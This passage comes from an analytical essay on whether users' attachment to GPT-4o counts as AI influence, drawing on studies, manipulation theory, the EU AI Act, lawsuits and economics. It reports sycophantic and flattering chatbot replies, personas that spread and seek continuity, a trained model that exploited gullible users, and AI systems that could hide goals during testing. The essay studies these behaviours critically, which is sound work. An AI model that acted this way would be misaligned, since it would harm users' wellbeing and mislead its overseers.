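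Lopez treats the persona as the agent and the model as something it runs on, because the same character can continue on several models. This shows that the character is portable but doesn't establish that it has goals, since a novel's hero can appear in many editions without having a will of his own. The report also relies mostly on public posts and has few full transcripts, so readers often can't tell whether the user or the chatbot first proposed something. Personas that opposed the spiral theme seemed to Lopez to mirror their users' views, which suggests a tendency to react to the user. Lopez also points out that biological parasites need not intend the harm they do.

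### A pattern that spreads without intent

*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that builds on Lopez's report, develops this comparison with biology. It argues that the parasite is a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona may sincerely seek peaceful coexistence while the pattern behind it spreads aggressively at people's expense. People want to help a kind or distressed persona, and this might even help the pattern spread.

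This is another form of selection. Texts become more common when people choose to repost them, much as replies become more common in approval training when raters prefer them. The texts don't need aims for this to happen. Suppose each post of one text leads to 1.2 further posts on average, while each post of another leads to 0.8. If the two start out equally common, after ten rounds there will be about 58 new copies of the first for every new copy of the second.

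The essay also argues that the way a pattern spreads affects how harmful it becomes. A persona in a long private relationship depends on its user staying functional and coming back, so selection should favor less harmful versions. A persona that spreads through public posts or training data can do more damage to its user and still spread. But the essay warns that even private relationships could favor personas that make users as devoted as possible while leaving them just able to cope.

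A reader commenting on *Persona Parasitology* thought that a model trained for engagement could easily learn to write mystical text when a conversation is already heading that way. If its rewards also covered later messages, it could learn to steer susceptible users toward mystical conversations. Learning to change people's personalities over months would require rewards that span many conversations, which the commenter thought beyond a model like GPT-4o for the next couple of years.

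The essay makes four predictions:

- Within about a year, distinct variants will appear that specialize in different ways of spreading.
- Habits that help a persona spread, such as seeking continuity and arguing for AI rights, will last, while symbols such as spirals will change more easily.
- If companies suppress the personas, subtler versions will appear within months.
- Cases will divide into mild and severe, with fewer in between.

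Only the prediction about variants has a test date. According to the essay, personas that still look uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. That date is only now arriving, and testing the prediction would require dated counts of the variants, which neither Lopez nor the essay provides. By the essay's criteria, the prediction would also fail if individual personas kept using several ways of spreading, as many of Lopez's cases did in 2025.

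Even good counts would be hard to interpret. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a decline could reflect the loss of the model where most cases began. The essay also allows for slower change if few people are affected, which would make a failed prediction easier to excuse. The division into mild and severe cases is even harder to check, since users in mild cases have little reason to report them. The predictions therefore don't support the theory yet. The essay's point about intent doesn't depend on them, because copying can spread a text whether or not the persona in it wants anything.

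### What the 391,000 messages show

Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* reports that chatbots were 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest after a user did. The figure comes from Moore and colleagues, who used a language model to label 391,562 messages from 19 participants' chat logs. Of the messages for which they could identify the chatbot's model, 81% came from conversations with GPT-4o. The labels for chatbot romance were relatively reliable, and in a small check, human raters agreed with 11 of the 12 "romantic" labels.

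The figure is an odds ratio, although the paper's text also calls it a likelihood. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 45,086 messages, or 11.5% of the total. If such messages were scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one among any three would be

1 − (1 − 0.115)³ = 0.31

Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises a 31% chance to about 77%, or 2.5 times the baseline. The chance itself cannot become 7.4 times as large, because that would exceed 100%.

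This fits a disposition to respond to romance with romance, but the comparison includes conversations about physics and inventions as well as romantic ones, so a user's romantic message is also a sign that the conversation is already romantic, whether the user or the chatbot started it. In one log, a user writing a screenplay fell in love with a character after the chatbot, playing that character, wrote love letters. Across all the logs, chatbots expressed romantic interest in 45,086 messages and users in 24,678.

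A chatbot with the goal of making people attached could produce the same pattern, since flirting only with users who flirted first, and not with the physicists, would serve that goal. If a user lost interest, a chatbot with only a reactive disposition would cool down too, while one with a goal might try to win the user back. The 7.4 figure describes what follows a romantic message, so it can't distinguish between the two.

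Moore and colleagues also found that after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Devoted users may both flirt more and write more, so this doesn't show that romance keeps people talking. Long conversations also contribute more messages to the analysis, and each of those messages usually has more conversation after it.

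The chatbots did more than mirror their users, however. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analyzed delusional statements in logs from 19 harmed users in the same research project. They modeled how much each such message raised the odds of further ones, and how quickly the effect faded. A user's message affected the chatbot strongly, but the effect halved in about half a chatbot turn. The effect of the chatbot's own messages on its later ones was weaker at first but took 2.5 turns to halve. Because these effects accumulated, the chatbot's earlier messages accounted for an average increase of 1.09 in the log-odds of a delusional reply, compared with 0.24 for the user's messages. These increases multiply the odds by about 3.0 and 1.3, respectively.

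A chatbot can thus keep a theme going after the user has stopped pushing it. This doesn't require a goal, since the model takes its earlier replies as input and tends to write more like them. That influence ends with the conversation unless the service or the user carries some of the text into the next one. Mehta and colleagues studied delusions, not romance. They could not experiment on the users, so unmeasured causes may explain part of the pattern. They also note that their labels describe what a chatbot wrote, not its internal state.

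### Systems with long memory and long tasks

The premise that nothing like a goal lasts between conversations fits a chatbot that starts afresh each time, but is less accurate for a 2026 system that keeps extensive notes and works on a task for days. Such a system may need to keep a goal across sessions to finish the task, though a person usually gives it that goal, such as moving a company's records to new software.

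The grid experiment shows that a model with fixed weights can represent a goal and change how it pursues it, and the business-software agent shows that editable notes can preserve what a system has learned. Neither involved a companion chatbot or a goal of keeping users, but they undermine the argument that a chatbot can't have a persistent goal because its weights don't change. An operator could write instructions telling a system to get users to return, or a developer could train it with rewards that depend on return visits.

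Researchers could test such a system with a simulated user over several weeks. At first, warm replies would bring the user back sooner. Halfway through, the researchers would reverse this, so that warm replies kept the user away. A system with only a warm disposition would stay warm, while one that pursued return visits and detected the change would become cooler, and its notes might show why. The researchers could then erase the notes to see whether the goal disappeared or returned from the weights or instructions.

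A negative result would not rule out a persistent goal. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system may fail to pursue a goal because it lacks the ability, and in this test it might miss the change. A system with a hidden goal might also behave well during a test if that served the goal. They conclude that researchers need to examine a model's internal activity as well as its behavior, and that there is not yet an established method for reliably attributing goals.

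The steering-vector trial provides good support for the claim that users' attachment to GPT-4o didn't require a persistent goal. It doesn't show that GPT-4o had no such goal, because the trial used a different model and attachment could develop either way. Proponents of the steering account still have to show that GPT-4o changed its methods across conversations to keep its users. Critics can call the goal an unnecessary assumption, but they can't say that anyone has ruled it out.

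## Does it count as AI influence if nothing intends it?

Whether unintended attachment counts as AI influence depends partly on which of three meanings of "influence" is used, and each meaning requires its own evidence.

### Three grades of influence

The weakest grade of influence is *making a difference*. A chatbot influences people in this sense if they would have wanted or done something else without it. Neither a chatbot nor a person needs any intention to do this. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of a very tall person who intimidates others without meaning to.

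ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, influenced people's feelings in this way. It followed strict rules and answered by mirroring part of what the user had written. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, quotes its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, who was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it. Nobody had trained ELIZA on ratings, so people's attachment to a chatbot doesn't show that selection produced that attachment.

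A stronger grade is *selected influence*, in which a behavior exists because of an effect it had in the past. Many flowers are brightly colored because plants with bright flowers attracted more bees and left more seeds. The color is there because it influences bees, even though plants have no intentions.

The strongest grade of influence is *steering*, in which a system represents an outcome and changes its methods to reach it. Steering toward users' loyalty over many conversations would require a persistent goal, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o had one.

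Each grade would need a different experiment. Researchers can test whether warmth makes a difference by removing it and seeing whether people feel or act differently. To test whether warmth is a selected influence, they would repeat the training with raters who don't enjoy warmth and see whether the model still becomes warm. To test for steering, they would change what works on users while the system is running and see whether it adapts.

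Kirk and colleagues ran the first experiment in their steering-vector trial, and the warmer versions made people sadder to stop using them. Williams and colleagues came close to the second with a model that learned to encourage harmful behavior because simulated users rated it well for doing so. GPT-4o is a harder case because some of its manner may have come from example dialogues, as social sycophancy mostly did in the small models that Yang and colleagues studied.

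The selection account therefore supports a claim of selected influence, to the extent that approval training made the model warm. It doesn't show steering and isn't meant to. But a behavior can have many effects, and it matters which of them the training selected.

### Selecting for approval and selecting for attachment

The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the relevant distinction, between selection *of* and selection *for*, in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using a child's toy. Balls of several sizes sit at the top of a cylinder divided by shelves, whose holes get smaller toward the bottom. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, because they end up at the bottom, but selection *for* small size, because only size affects whether a ball passes through a hole.

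Thumbs-up training selects replies for approval, just as the balls are selected for size. If two replies each get a thumbs-up from 60% of users, but one also makes people fonder of the chatbot, training on the clicks doesn't favor that one. If pleasing replies also tend to make people attached, the training will produce a chatbot people get attached to, but the attachment is a by-product, like the color of the balls.

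This holds most clearly for paid raters, who compare two replies to a stranger's message and have no bond with the model. It is less certain for clicks by regular users, since someone already fond of a chatbot may give a thumbs-up to a reply that a newcomer wouldn't like. Replies that made people fond of the chatbot would then raise its later ratings, making attachment one cause of a high score. Training that scores each reply separately wouldn't credit the earlier replies for those later ratings, but choosing between finished models by their ratings could favor a model that builds attachment.

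Choosing models by return rate comes closer to selection for attachment. Imagine, with invented figures, that 40% of users return to an ordinary version of a chatbot. Making it more useful adds 5 percentage points, and making it more attaching adds another 5. A company compares four versions:

| Version | Return rate | Return rate if attachment brought nobody back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 40% |
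| More useful | 45% | 45% |
| More attaching | 45% | 40% |
| Both | 50% | 45% |

The company releases the version with both improvements. If fond users were no more likely to return, that version would only tie with the more useful one. Attachment therefore helped it win, so in Sober's sense the company selected for attachment, even if it measured only return visits and took them as a sign of usefulness.

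The conclusion depends on why people come back. If they returned only because a version was more useful, and the more useful versions happened to be warmer, the company would again have selected models that foster attachment without selecting them for that reason. A return rate alone doesn't distinguish returning for usefulness from returning out of attachment, but comparing equally useful versions could.

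Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that repeatedly retraining and tuning recommendation systems might likewise favor manipulative strategies that increase profits, but they don't report a case of this.

There is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o was selected for approval, since OpenAI used thumbs-up data and reportedly trained on users' choices between replies. The evidence that it was selected for attachment is thinner, and consists mainly of employees' statements about return visits to the short-lived HH version. Meta's character models are a better example of possible selection for attachment, because Meta repeatedly chose versions by how regularly people used them. But Meta's published measures don't separate attachment from enjoyment either.

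### Manipulation among animals

Biologists have long described influence without intention, and some call it manipulation. In a 1978 essay, *Animal Signals: Information or Manipulation?*, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued against the view that animals signal mainly to share information. They proposed that a signal is a way for one animal to use another's senses and muscles. For example, a male cricket sings and the female walks to his burrow, so he doesn't have to drag her there. Natural selection favored males whose songs had this effect, and that explanation holds whether or not a cricket knows what his song does.

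In this sense, a warm reply is a manipulative signal if training kept it because of what it made people do. Users helped to produce such replies because their ratings determined which ones became common, just as females' responses determined which songs spread. Warm replies can therefore influence people even though people chose the ones they liked.

The comparison fails because a cricket benefits from singing, but it is hard to name anything a model gains from pleasing a user. A cricket that attracts a mate leaves offspring that inherit his tendency to sing. When a reply pleases a user, training strengthens the disposition behind it, and the company may keep a subscriber. The model's manner may continue in the next version, as a song continues in the next generation, but that counts as a benefit to the model only if we already think of it as having interests. In this respect, a chatbot is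 more like a dog breed whose owners kept choosing the puppies with the most appealing faces.

Dawkins and Krebs also used "manipulation" without implying that anyone had done wrong or come to harm. A female cricket that follows a song may find a good mate. In their sense, a chatbot can manipulate people to their benefit, so calling GPT-4o manipulative doesn't make the criticism its critics intend. Philosophers and lawyers use a narrower concept.

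### Is a flattering reply manipulative?

Definitions of manipulation are easier to compare using a single example. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she hung up on her sister during an argument about their mother's care, and asks whether she was wrong. The chatbot answers that she was right, that few people have such self-respect, and that it is always there for her. She feels better and doesn't call her sister. Suppose also that training for approval made such replies common, and that the model has no persistent goal.

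Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition. They describe four properties that a definition of manipulation might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* for a behavior if the behavior increases its reward during training. To find incentives, the researchers recommend drawing a diagram of causes. There is an incentive to affect something if a path runs through it from the system's action to its reward. For thumbs-up training, one path is clear:

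reply → user feels pleased → thumbs-up

So there was an incentive to please the woman. There was an incentive to make her attached to the chatbot only if another path ran from the reply through attachment to the reward. Sober's distinction gives the same answer. Her quarrel with her sister isn't on a path to the reward unless users who lose touch with their families rate chatbots more highly.

An incentive doesn't guarantee that a system will act on it, so Carroll and colleagues consider *intent* separately. On their definition, a system intends a behavior if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. They also discuss Ashton's stricter conditions, which require that the system had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

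The chatbot had alternatives, since it could have asked for the sister's side of the story. It might observe the woman's pleasure in her next message, but without a record of later conversations it can't observe whether she becomes attached. It is also unclear how it would benefit. So by these conditions, the reply was probably not intended to make her attached. It is less clear whether the model intended to please her, since while writing it could represent that praise tends to please people.

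Carroll and colleagues have a good reason to hesitate before leaving intent out of the definition. A system trying out random behavior in training might do something covert and harmful once, by accident, and calling that manipulation seems too strict. But the flattering reply isn't an accident, because training made such replies common by rewarding them. A definition could exclude accidents by requiring that training selected for the influence, instead of requiring intent. It would then cover systematic behavior that no one planned, which a definition based on intent misses.

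*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change them. The woman knows that she is talking to a chatbot and that it is praising her. She may not know that people's ratings made it inclined to praise, or that it would have told her sister much the same. Carroll and colleagues say it is unclear which kind of ignorance should count. Nearly every chatbot conversation is covert if ignorance of the training process is enough, but almost none is if the system itself must be hidden.

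To judge *harm*, we have to compare what happened with an alternative. The woman may be better off than if she had talked to nobody that night, and worse off than if she had received a kind but candid answer. Carroll and colleagues warn that choosing the alternative involves a value judgment. The candid answer seems the right comparison here because the developer could have trained the model to give it. Cheng and colleagues made roughly this comparison and found that sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a relationship. The harm was modest on average, though an estrangement can hurt a particular family much more.

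#### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum developed the best-known account of online manipulation. They define manipulation as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, a definition that Carroll and colleagues quote. The chatbot in the example lacks the intention, so by this standard it doesn't manipulate the woman. Its developer might, but only if the developer meant to exploit her.

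The other parts of the definition fit better. The model that Williams and colleagues trained selectively exploited gullible users, whether or not it intended to.

Critics have also questioned whether manipulation must be hidden. Klenk describes an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which can work even on buyers who know what she is doing. Another of Klenk's examples is a subscription that is deliberately tiresome to cancel. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, add guilt trips, which the victim often recognizes. Klenk also thinks the hidden-influence view shifts part of the burden to victims, because if manipulation ends once people can see it, the natural remedy is to teach them to spot it.

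This objection matters for GPT-4o, whose defenders knew its manner well and liked it. On the hidden-influence view, a notice reading "this chatbot tends to flatter you" could stop the chatbot's replies from counting as manipulation without changing any of them. That seems wrong if the praise works just as well after the notice. But informed users can more easily discount the praise or switch to another model, so whether the influence is hidden still affects how serious it is.

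#### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes defining manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but whose means aren't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. A manipulator may tell the truth or lie, depending on what works. The definition excludes pure accidents because the influence must be directed at some goal.

The flattering reply seems to meet the second part. If such replies became common because people liked them, and not because they helped people judge their own conduct, then a concern for reasons doesn't explain the reply. The first part is harder to meet, since a model without a goal apparently doesn't aim at anything. Klenk answers that a goal can be a function. He writes that animals, automated systems and even simple artifacts have goals in this sense, and gives the example of the "watch next video" option, whose function is to make people do something,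 whether or not the software intends it.

It isn't obvious which function a reply has. One way to decide is to ask what the makers built the system for. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as an assistant, so on this approach the function of the reply is to help, and flattery is a malfunction rather than something the assistant aims at.

Another way is to ask which past effect explains why the behavior exists. Many philosophers of biology define functions this way. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. On this approach, the function of the flattering reply is to win approval. If the model learned only from ratings, the woman's attachment is a side effect, like the thumping. If the company chose versions by return rate, and attachment was one reason people returned, then producing attachment is also a function of the reply.

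The approach based on past effects is better here, because past effects explain why the flattery is there and the makers' stated purpose doesn't. Under this approach, Klenk's account can apply to a model without intentions. The flattering reply manipulates the woman into approving of it, but we would need evidence of selection for attachment to say that it also manipulates her into attachment.

If approval training gives every reply the function of winning approval, then even a correct spreadsheet formula is manipulative. Klenk recognizes that his view might make all generative AI manipulative, which would be useless for telling good uses from bad ones. He suggests a useful test, which is to compare the reply with the one the system would have given if it had aimed to reveal reasons. The spreadsheet formula would be the same, but the reply to the woman would have asked what her sister said.

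The test works less well for warmth. Suppose a man writes that his wife died last week, and the chatbot replies tenderly. A system that aimed only to reveal reasons might have little to tell him, so its reply would differ from the chatbot's, and the test would classify the condolences as manipulation. But people sometimes write to a chatbot for comfort rather than reasons. The indifference view is therefore plausible for sycophancy, which replaces reasons the user needed, but works poorly for warmth when the user didn't need reasons.

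In early 2024, Klenk treated generative AI that developers tune for effective influence as a future possibility. Meta's character models have since come close to it, as their developers openly trained them to be engaging. But fictional characters are supposed to be engaging, and we don't call a novel manipulative because its author cared more about keeping readers than about giving them reasons. We would judge a character model differently if it gave a lonely user advice about her life.

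### The test in the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain systems whose techniques are subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". The ban covers techniques that are meant to distort people's behavior materially, and also techniques that merely have that effect. Because the effect is enough, nobody has to prove that anyone intended the distortion.

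The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret "purposefully" broadly, although the word seems to require a purpose. They apply it to techniques that are designed to undermine a person's free choice or "objectively aim" to do so. The prohibition therefore includes systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". The Commission's two examples are that a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contains many of them, or because they can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. The second is close to the mechanism in the selection account.

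In its guidelines, the Commission makes an exception for manipulative behavior that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken suitable steps to prevent and reduce any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It doesn't define "incidental". The distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" is one way to draw the line. On that reading, a technique isn't incidental if training rewarded it for its effect on people, even if it surprised the developer. Flattery from approval training would then fall under the rule, while an attachment that was only a by-product might not. But the Commission hasn't adopted this interpretation, and its guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

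A flattering chatbot would also have to meet the other conditions. Its technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between these steps. The Commission says the prohibitions should have a narrow scope because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that common, lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not manipulative in themselves.

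Most users' loyalty to GPT-4o would probably not meet the harm condition, because missing a product or signing a petition to save it isn't a significant harm. Severe dependence could meet it. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses humanlike features and emotional cues to make users dependent, leading to "addiction-like behaviour" and possibly suicide. In another, a well-being chatbot encourages excessive exercise, and the prohibition applies even though the provider meant to keep people healthy. The harm need not have happened yet, but there must be sufficient evidence that the system can cause it.

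Krook doubts that the Act will do much about long, emotionally close conversations with chatbots. He accepts that it covers harm that builds up over time, but points out that each conversation can seem insignificant even if together they worsen a person's mental health over months or years. He also argues that telling users they are talking to a machine doesn't stop them from becoming close to it, and cites evidence that such labels can increase their trust. The companion-app example meets part of his concern, but it would still be hard to prove that a particular manner of reply caused the harm, rather than the loneliness that brought someone to the app.

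No ruling has yet shown how the test applies to chatbots that developers train on approval. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025, but the rules for enforcing them only since August 2, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* instead puts the start of enforcement in August 2025, and notes that about a year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. In the Commission's consultation, most of the member states present saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, partly because they had little experience applying it.

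### Whose influence is it?

A warm chatbot's effect depends on the model, the company that trains and sells it, and the people who use it. To find out whose influence it is, one could hold two of these fixed and vary the third.

Kirk and colleagues' trial did this for the model, and its warmth clearly made a difference.

The company is harder to vary without also changing the model. Suppose two companies run the same open model for similar customers. One presents it as an office assistant, while the other gives it a name and a face and has it message customers who have been away for three days. The second company's customers would probably become more attached, even though the weights are identical. But a developer's most important decisions are how to train the model and which version to release. Changing those decisions also changes the model, so this experiment can't isolate their effects.

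Users also react differently to the same model. In the trial, some people who had the same version chose to say goodbye to it, while others left without doing so.

So each of the three makes a difference, but their shares can't be added up. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of users become attached when the model is warm and the users are lonely, but only 2% do when either condition is missing. Replacing the warm model with a plain one would reduce attachment by 8 percentage points, and so would replacing the lonely users with people who aren't lonely. Those reductions add up to 16 points, more than the 10 points of attachment there were to begin with, so it makes no sense to ask what fraction of the attachment is due to the model.

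Attributing the influence to someone depends on who controlled its causes, who could have foreseen the effect, and who gained from it. On all three counts, there is a strong case for calling it the company's influence, exerted through a product. OpenAI chose the reward signals and the version to release, and it earned money from the people who stayed. Similarly, we attribute the pull of a slot machine to the casino and the manufacturer rather than to the machine. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible for their systems even when the systems behave unpredictably.

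The company need not have intended the result. Klenk describes website owners who use software that tests several designs and adopts the most effective one. An owner who only wants more sales may end up with a manipulative design that he never chose or even looked at. In Klenk's view, he can still be said to act manipulatively because he didn't care how the design worked. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, similarly holds that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A company that releases whichever chatbot brings the most people back, without asking why they return, is in much the same position as the website owner.

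OpenAI's defenders can reply that the company didn't choose this effect. Its release tests had not measured sycophancy, and GPT-4o's particular charm may have come partly from luck in training. The attachment also worked against the company when users protested its attempt to retire the model, and it is odd to describe that protest as OpenAI's influence.

The last point is weaker than it looks, because a company can lose control of an effect it produced. The other two are reasonable for GPT-4o's first year, but less so as the company learned more. By May 2025 OpenAI had publicly explained how user feedback could favor agreeable replies, and by August it knew how attached some users were. From then on, it could foresee attachment when it decided how warm its models should be. That doesn't necessarily mean it intended the attachment, but it can no longer say it had no part in choosing it.

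The influence can be attributed to the company and still be AI influence, just as an advertisement's influence is also the advertiser's. The phrase "AI influence" is accurate if it means that a trained system's behavior changes what people want, and that training selected the behavior for its effect on them, but it is misleading if it suggests that the model is a party to the dispute with its own interests. In GPT-4o's case, the evidence supports calling it "the influence of OpenAI's model."

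### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

American plaintiffs have asked courts to treat the matter as a product defect. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. Adam, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' claims include strict product liability, for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence and wrongful death. They allege that OpenAI's design choices, including GPT-4o's humanlike manner, constant validation and memory of earlier conversations, made their son dependent on it. Seven more suits, four of them over suicides, followed in California in November 2025. These allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to release despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

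Under strict liability, plaintiffs don't have to prove that anyone intended the harm. In California they can show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. An effect that nobody wanted can therefore be a defect, whether or not the model had a goal. The plaintiffs in these cases present attachment as a step toward the actual injuries, which are deaths and breakdowns. They therefore have to prove that the design caused a particular person's harm, which is much harder than showing that warmth raises attachment on average.

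The suits also make claims about what OpenAI knew. In October 2025 the Raine family amended their complaint to accuse the company of intentional misconduct, saying it had deliberately weakened its rules for conversations about suicide. In November OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam Raine's death, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. At the end of 2025 all eight suits were pending and none had gone before a jury.

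The families thus emphasize the design as a cause of the conversations, while OpenAI emphasizes the user's conduct. Arizona's attorney general has instead accused the company of concealment. If she is right, the covert part of the influence lies in what OpenAI told its customers, and a court could find against the company without deciding whether the model manipulated anyone.

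## Are preferences shaped by a product still ordinary consumer preferences?

The families suing OpenAI treat GPT-4o as a defective product, while its defenders treat it as a good one that OpenAI took away. The defenders offer the best case for calling these ordinary consumer preferences. Adults used a service for months, judged it by what it did for them, and complained when the company replaced it with something they liked less. Training the model on user approval doesn't obviously make their preferences less ordinary. A bakery that stops making the loaves nobody buys also lets approval shape what it sells, and its customers' taste for the remaining loaves is still their own. Calling a loyal user manipulated also requires claiming to know her interests better than she does.

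*Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025) examined the August 2025 dispute over GPT-5 on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Many users complained that GPT-5 performed worse or that they could no longer choose their model, and some posted replies from GPT-5 and GPT-4o side by side as evidence. Supporters of GPT-5 tended to answer that these users were lonely, or used ChatGPT for conversation rather than "real work".

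The consumer-preference account combines three claims, and the selection account conflicts with only part of it:

- No AI is scheming to keep its users. Someone who holds the selection account can grant this, since the explanation needs only dispositions.
- The preference belongs to the users. They sincerely have it and act on it, which the selection account also grants. Whether the preference settles what is good for them remains open, because people can sincerely want something and still object to how they came to want it.
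- The protest shows nothing beyond customer demand. The selection account disputes this. If approval training made GPT-4o warm, and its warmth attached people, then the protest is also evidence of what the training did to the customers.

Showing that no AI is scheming doesn't settle whether demand for chatbots reflects ordinary consumer preferences, because a product can shape what people want without having goals. A smoker's craving is his own, for example, but nicotine helps cause it. The comparison is limited to this point, since the evidence that chatbots are addictive is weak.

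### Galbraith and Hayek on learned wants

Long before chatbots existed, economists argued about wants that products create. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked the idea that producing more goods is urgent because people want them. He argued that production creates many of the wants it satisfies, passively when people see what their neighbors have and actively through advertising.

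Galbraith thought wants with odd origins could still be worth satisfying. If demons made a man crave silk shirts or orange squash every morning, it would make sense to supply those goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and each new shirt stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more shirts or fewer demons. Galbraith concluded that a society that produces more isn't necessarily better off, because its wants may have grown along with its output.

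His argument helps interpret users' protests when a company withdraws a chatbot. Suppose a man rates the companionship in his life at 6 out of 10. After he starts talking to a warm chatbot, the rating rises to 7, but he also comes to need the nightly conversation. When the company withdraws the model, the rating falls to 4. He protests about a real loss of 3 points, but the chatbot had raised his rating by only 1 point, and he is now 2 points worse off than if he had never used it. The protest reflects what people lose when a product disappears, which can be much more than they gained from it. The loss hurts just as much even though the product created the want, so the argument doesn't excuse a company for withdrawing a model abruptly.

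Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed with Galbraith that society creates most wants but denied that this makes them unimportant. He wrote that only food, shelter and sex are probably innate wants, and that people learn to want nearly everything else from the society around them. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any. If that made the want unimportant, Hayek's taste for Jane Austen would have little value, and schools would be wrong to teach children to enjoy literature. This is a good reply to the claim that a preference doesn't count if a product created it.

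Hayek also denied that any producer can determine what people want. A producer's efforts are one influence among many, and they compete with the efforts of rivals and the example of other consumers. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine consumers' wants.

OpenAI plainly couldn't do that in 2025. It wanted people to like GPT-5, and many didn't. Rival chatbots were also easy to reach.

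Still, a chatbot company can influence people in ways that advertisers in 1961 could not. Those advertisers showed everyone the same picture and waited for the sales figures, while a chatbot company can record reactions to millions of separate replies and train on them. Hayek expected the example of other people to outweigh pressure from a single producer, but that example has less force in a private conversation. The company's influence is probably stronger than Hayek assumed for an ordinary producer, but well short of the control that would have proved Galbraith right.

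Galbraith's argument applies more to a user's attachment to a particular chatbot than to the need for company behind it. He noted that nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food, and a lonely person likewise doesn't need a chatbot to teach her that she wants company. But a chatbot can make her want one particular companion, as GPT-4o did for users who refused any replacement.

Galbraith's argument would also apply to the need for company if chatbots made people lonelier. He describes a man who collects money for more hospital beds and doesn't notice that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to keep the beds full. Kirk and colleagues found no increase in loneliness from chatbot use in their month-long trial.

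### When a product changes the people who judge it

Approval training adds a problem that Galbraith and Hayek didn't consider. Developers judge a chatbot by people's preferences, which the chatbot may be changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores actions by a fixed rule. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ, so the same person may score the same action differently later.

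In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than nagging her. She ends up eating badly and feeling content about it. She then approves of what the assistant did, though it might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

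Another example has numbers. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing. Bob scores the conspiracy material at −100 before he believes in it and +100 afterwards. If doing nothing scores 0, five rounds give these totals:

| Whose judgment counts | Show him the material every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is in each round | +300 | 0 |
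| Bob as he was at the start | −500 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +500 | 0 |

If Bob's judgment in each round counts, converting him becomes worthwhile in the third round. The mathematics doesn't determine whether to use his judgment from before or after the conversion. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. If the story were about a boy who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, instead of about conspiracy theories, most people would side with the boy's later view. Hayek makes the same point about literature less formally.

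Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose judgment should count, and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or forbids too much. One of the cautious rules accepts a system only if it satisfies

expected score with the system, judged by θ ≥ expected score without it, judged by θ

for every state θ the person could reach. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, and the piano lessons would fail too. For GPT-4o, the result would depend on the user. A writer who had it edit her drafts might have approved both before and after she got used to it. If another user gradually dropped his friends for it, his earlier self would probably have objected.

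The framework also shows why demand isn't an independent check on a chatbot's quality, since people who have grown fond of its manner may rate it more highly. New ratings might not correct this because, as Carroll and colleagues note, people whose preferences a system has already changed may say they want to stay as they are. Nobody has shown that this happened at OpenAI. A developer could look for it by comparing ratings from long-time users with ratings from people who have never used the model.

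### Songs, novels and dogs

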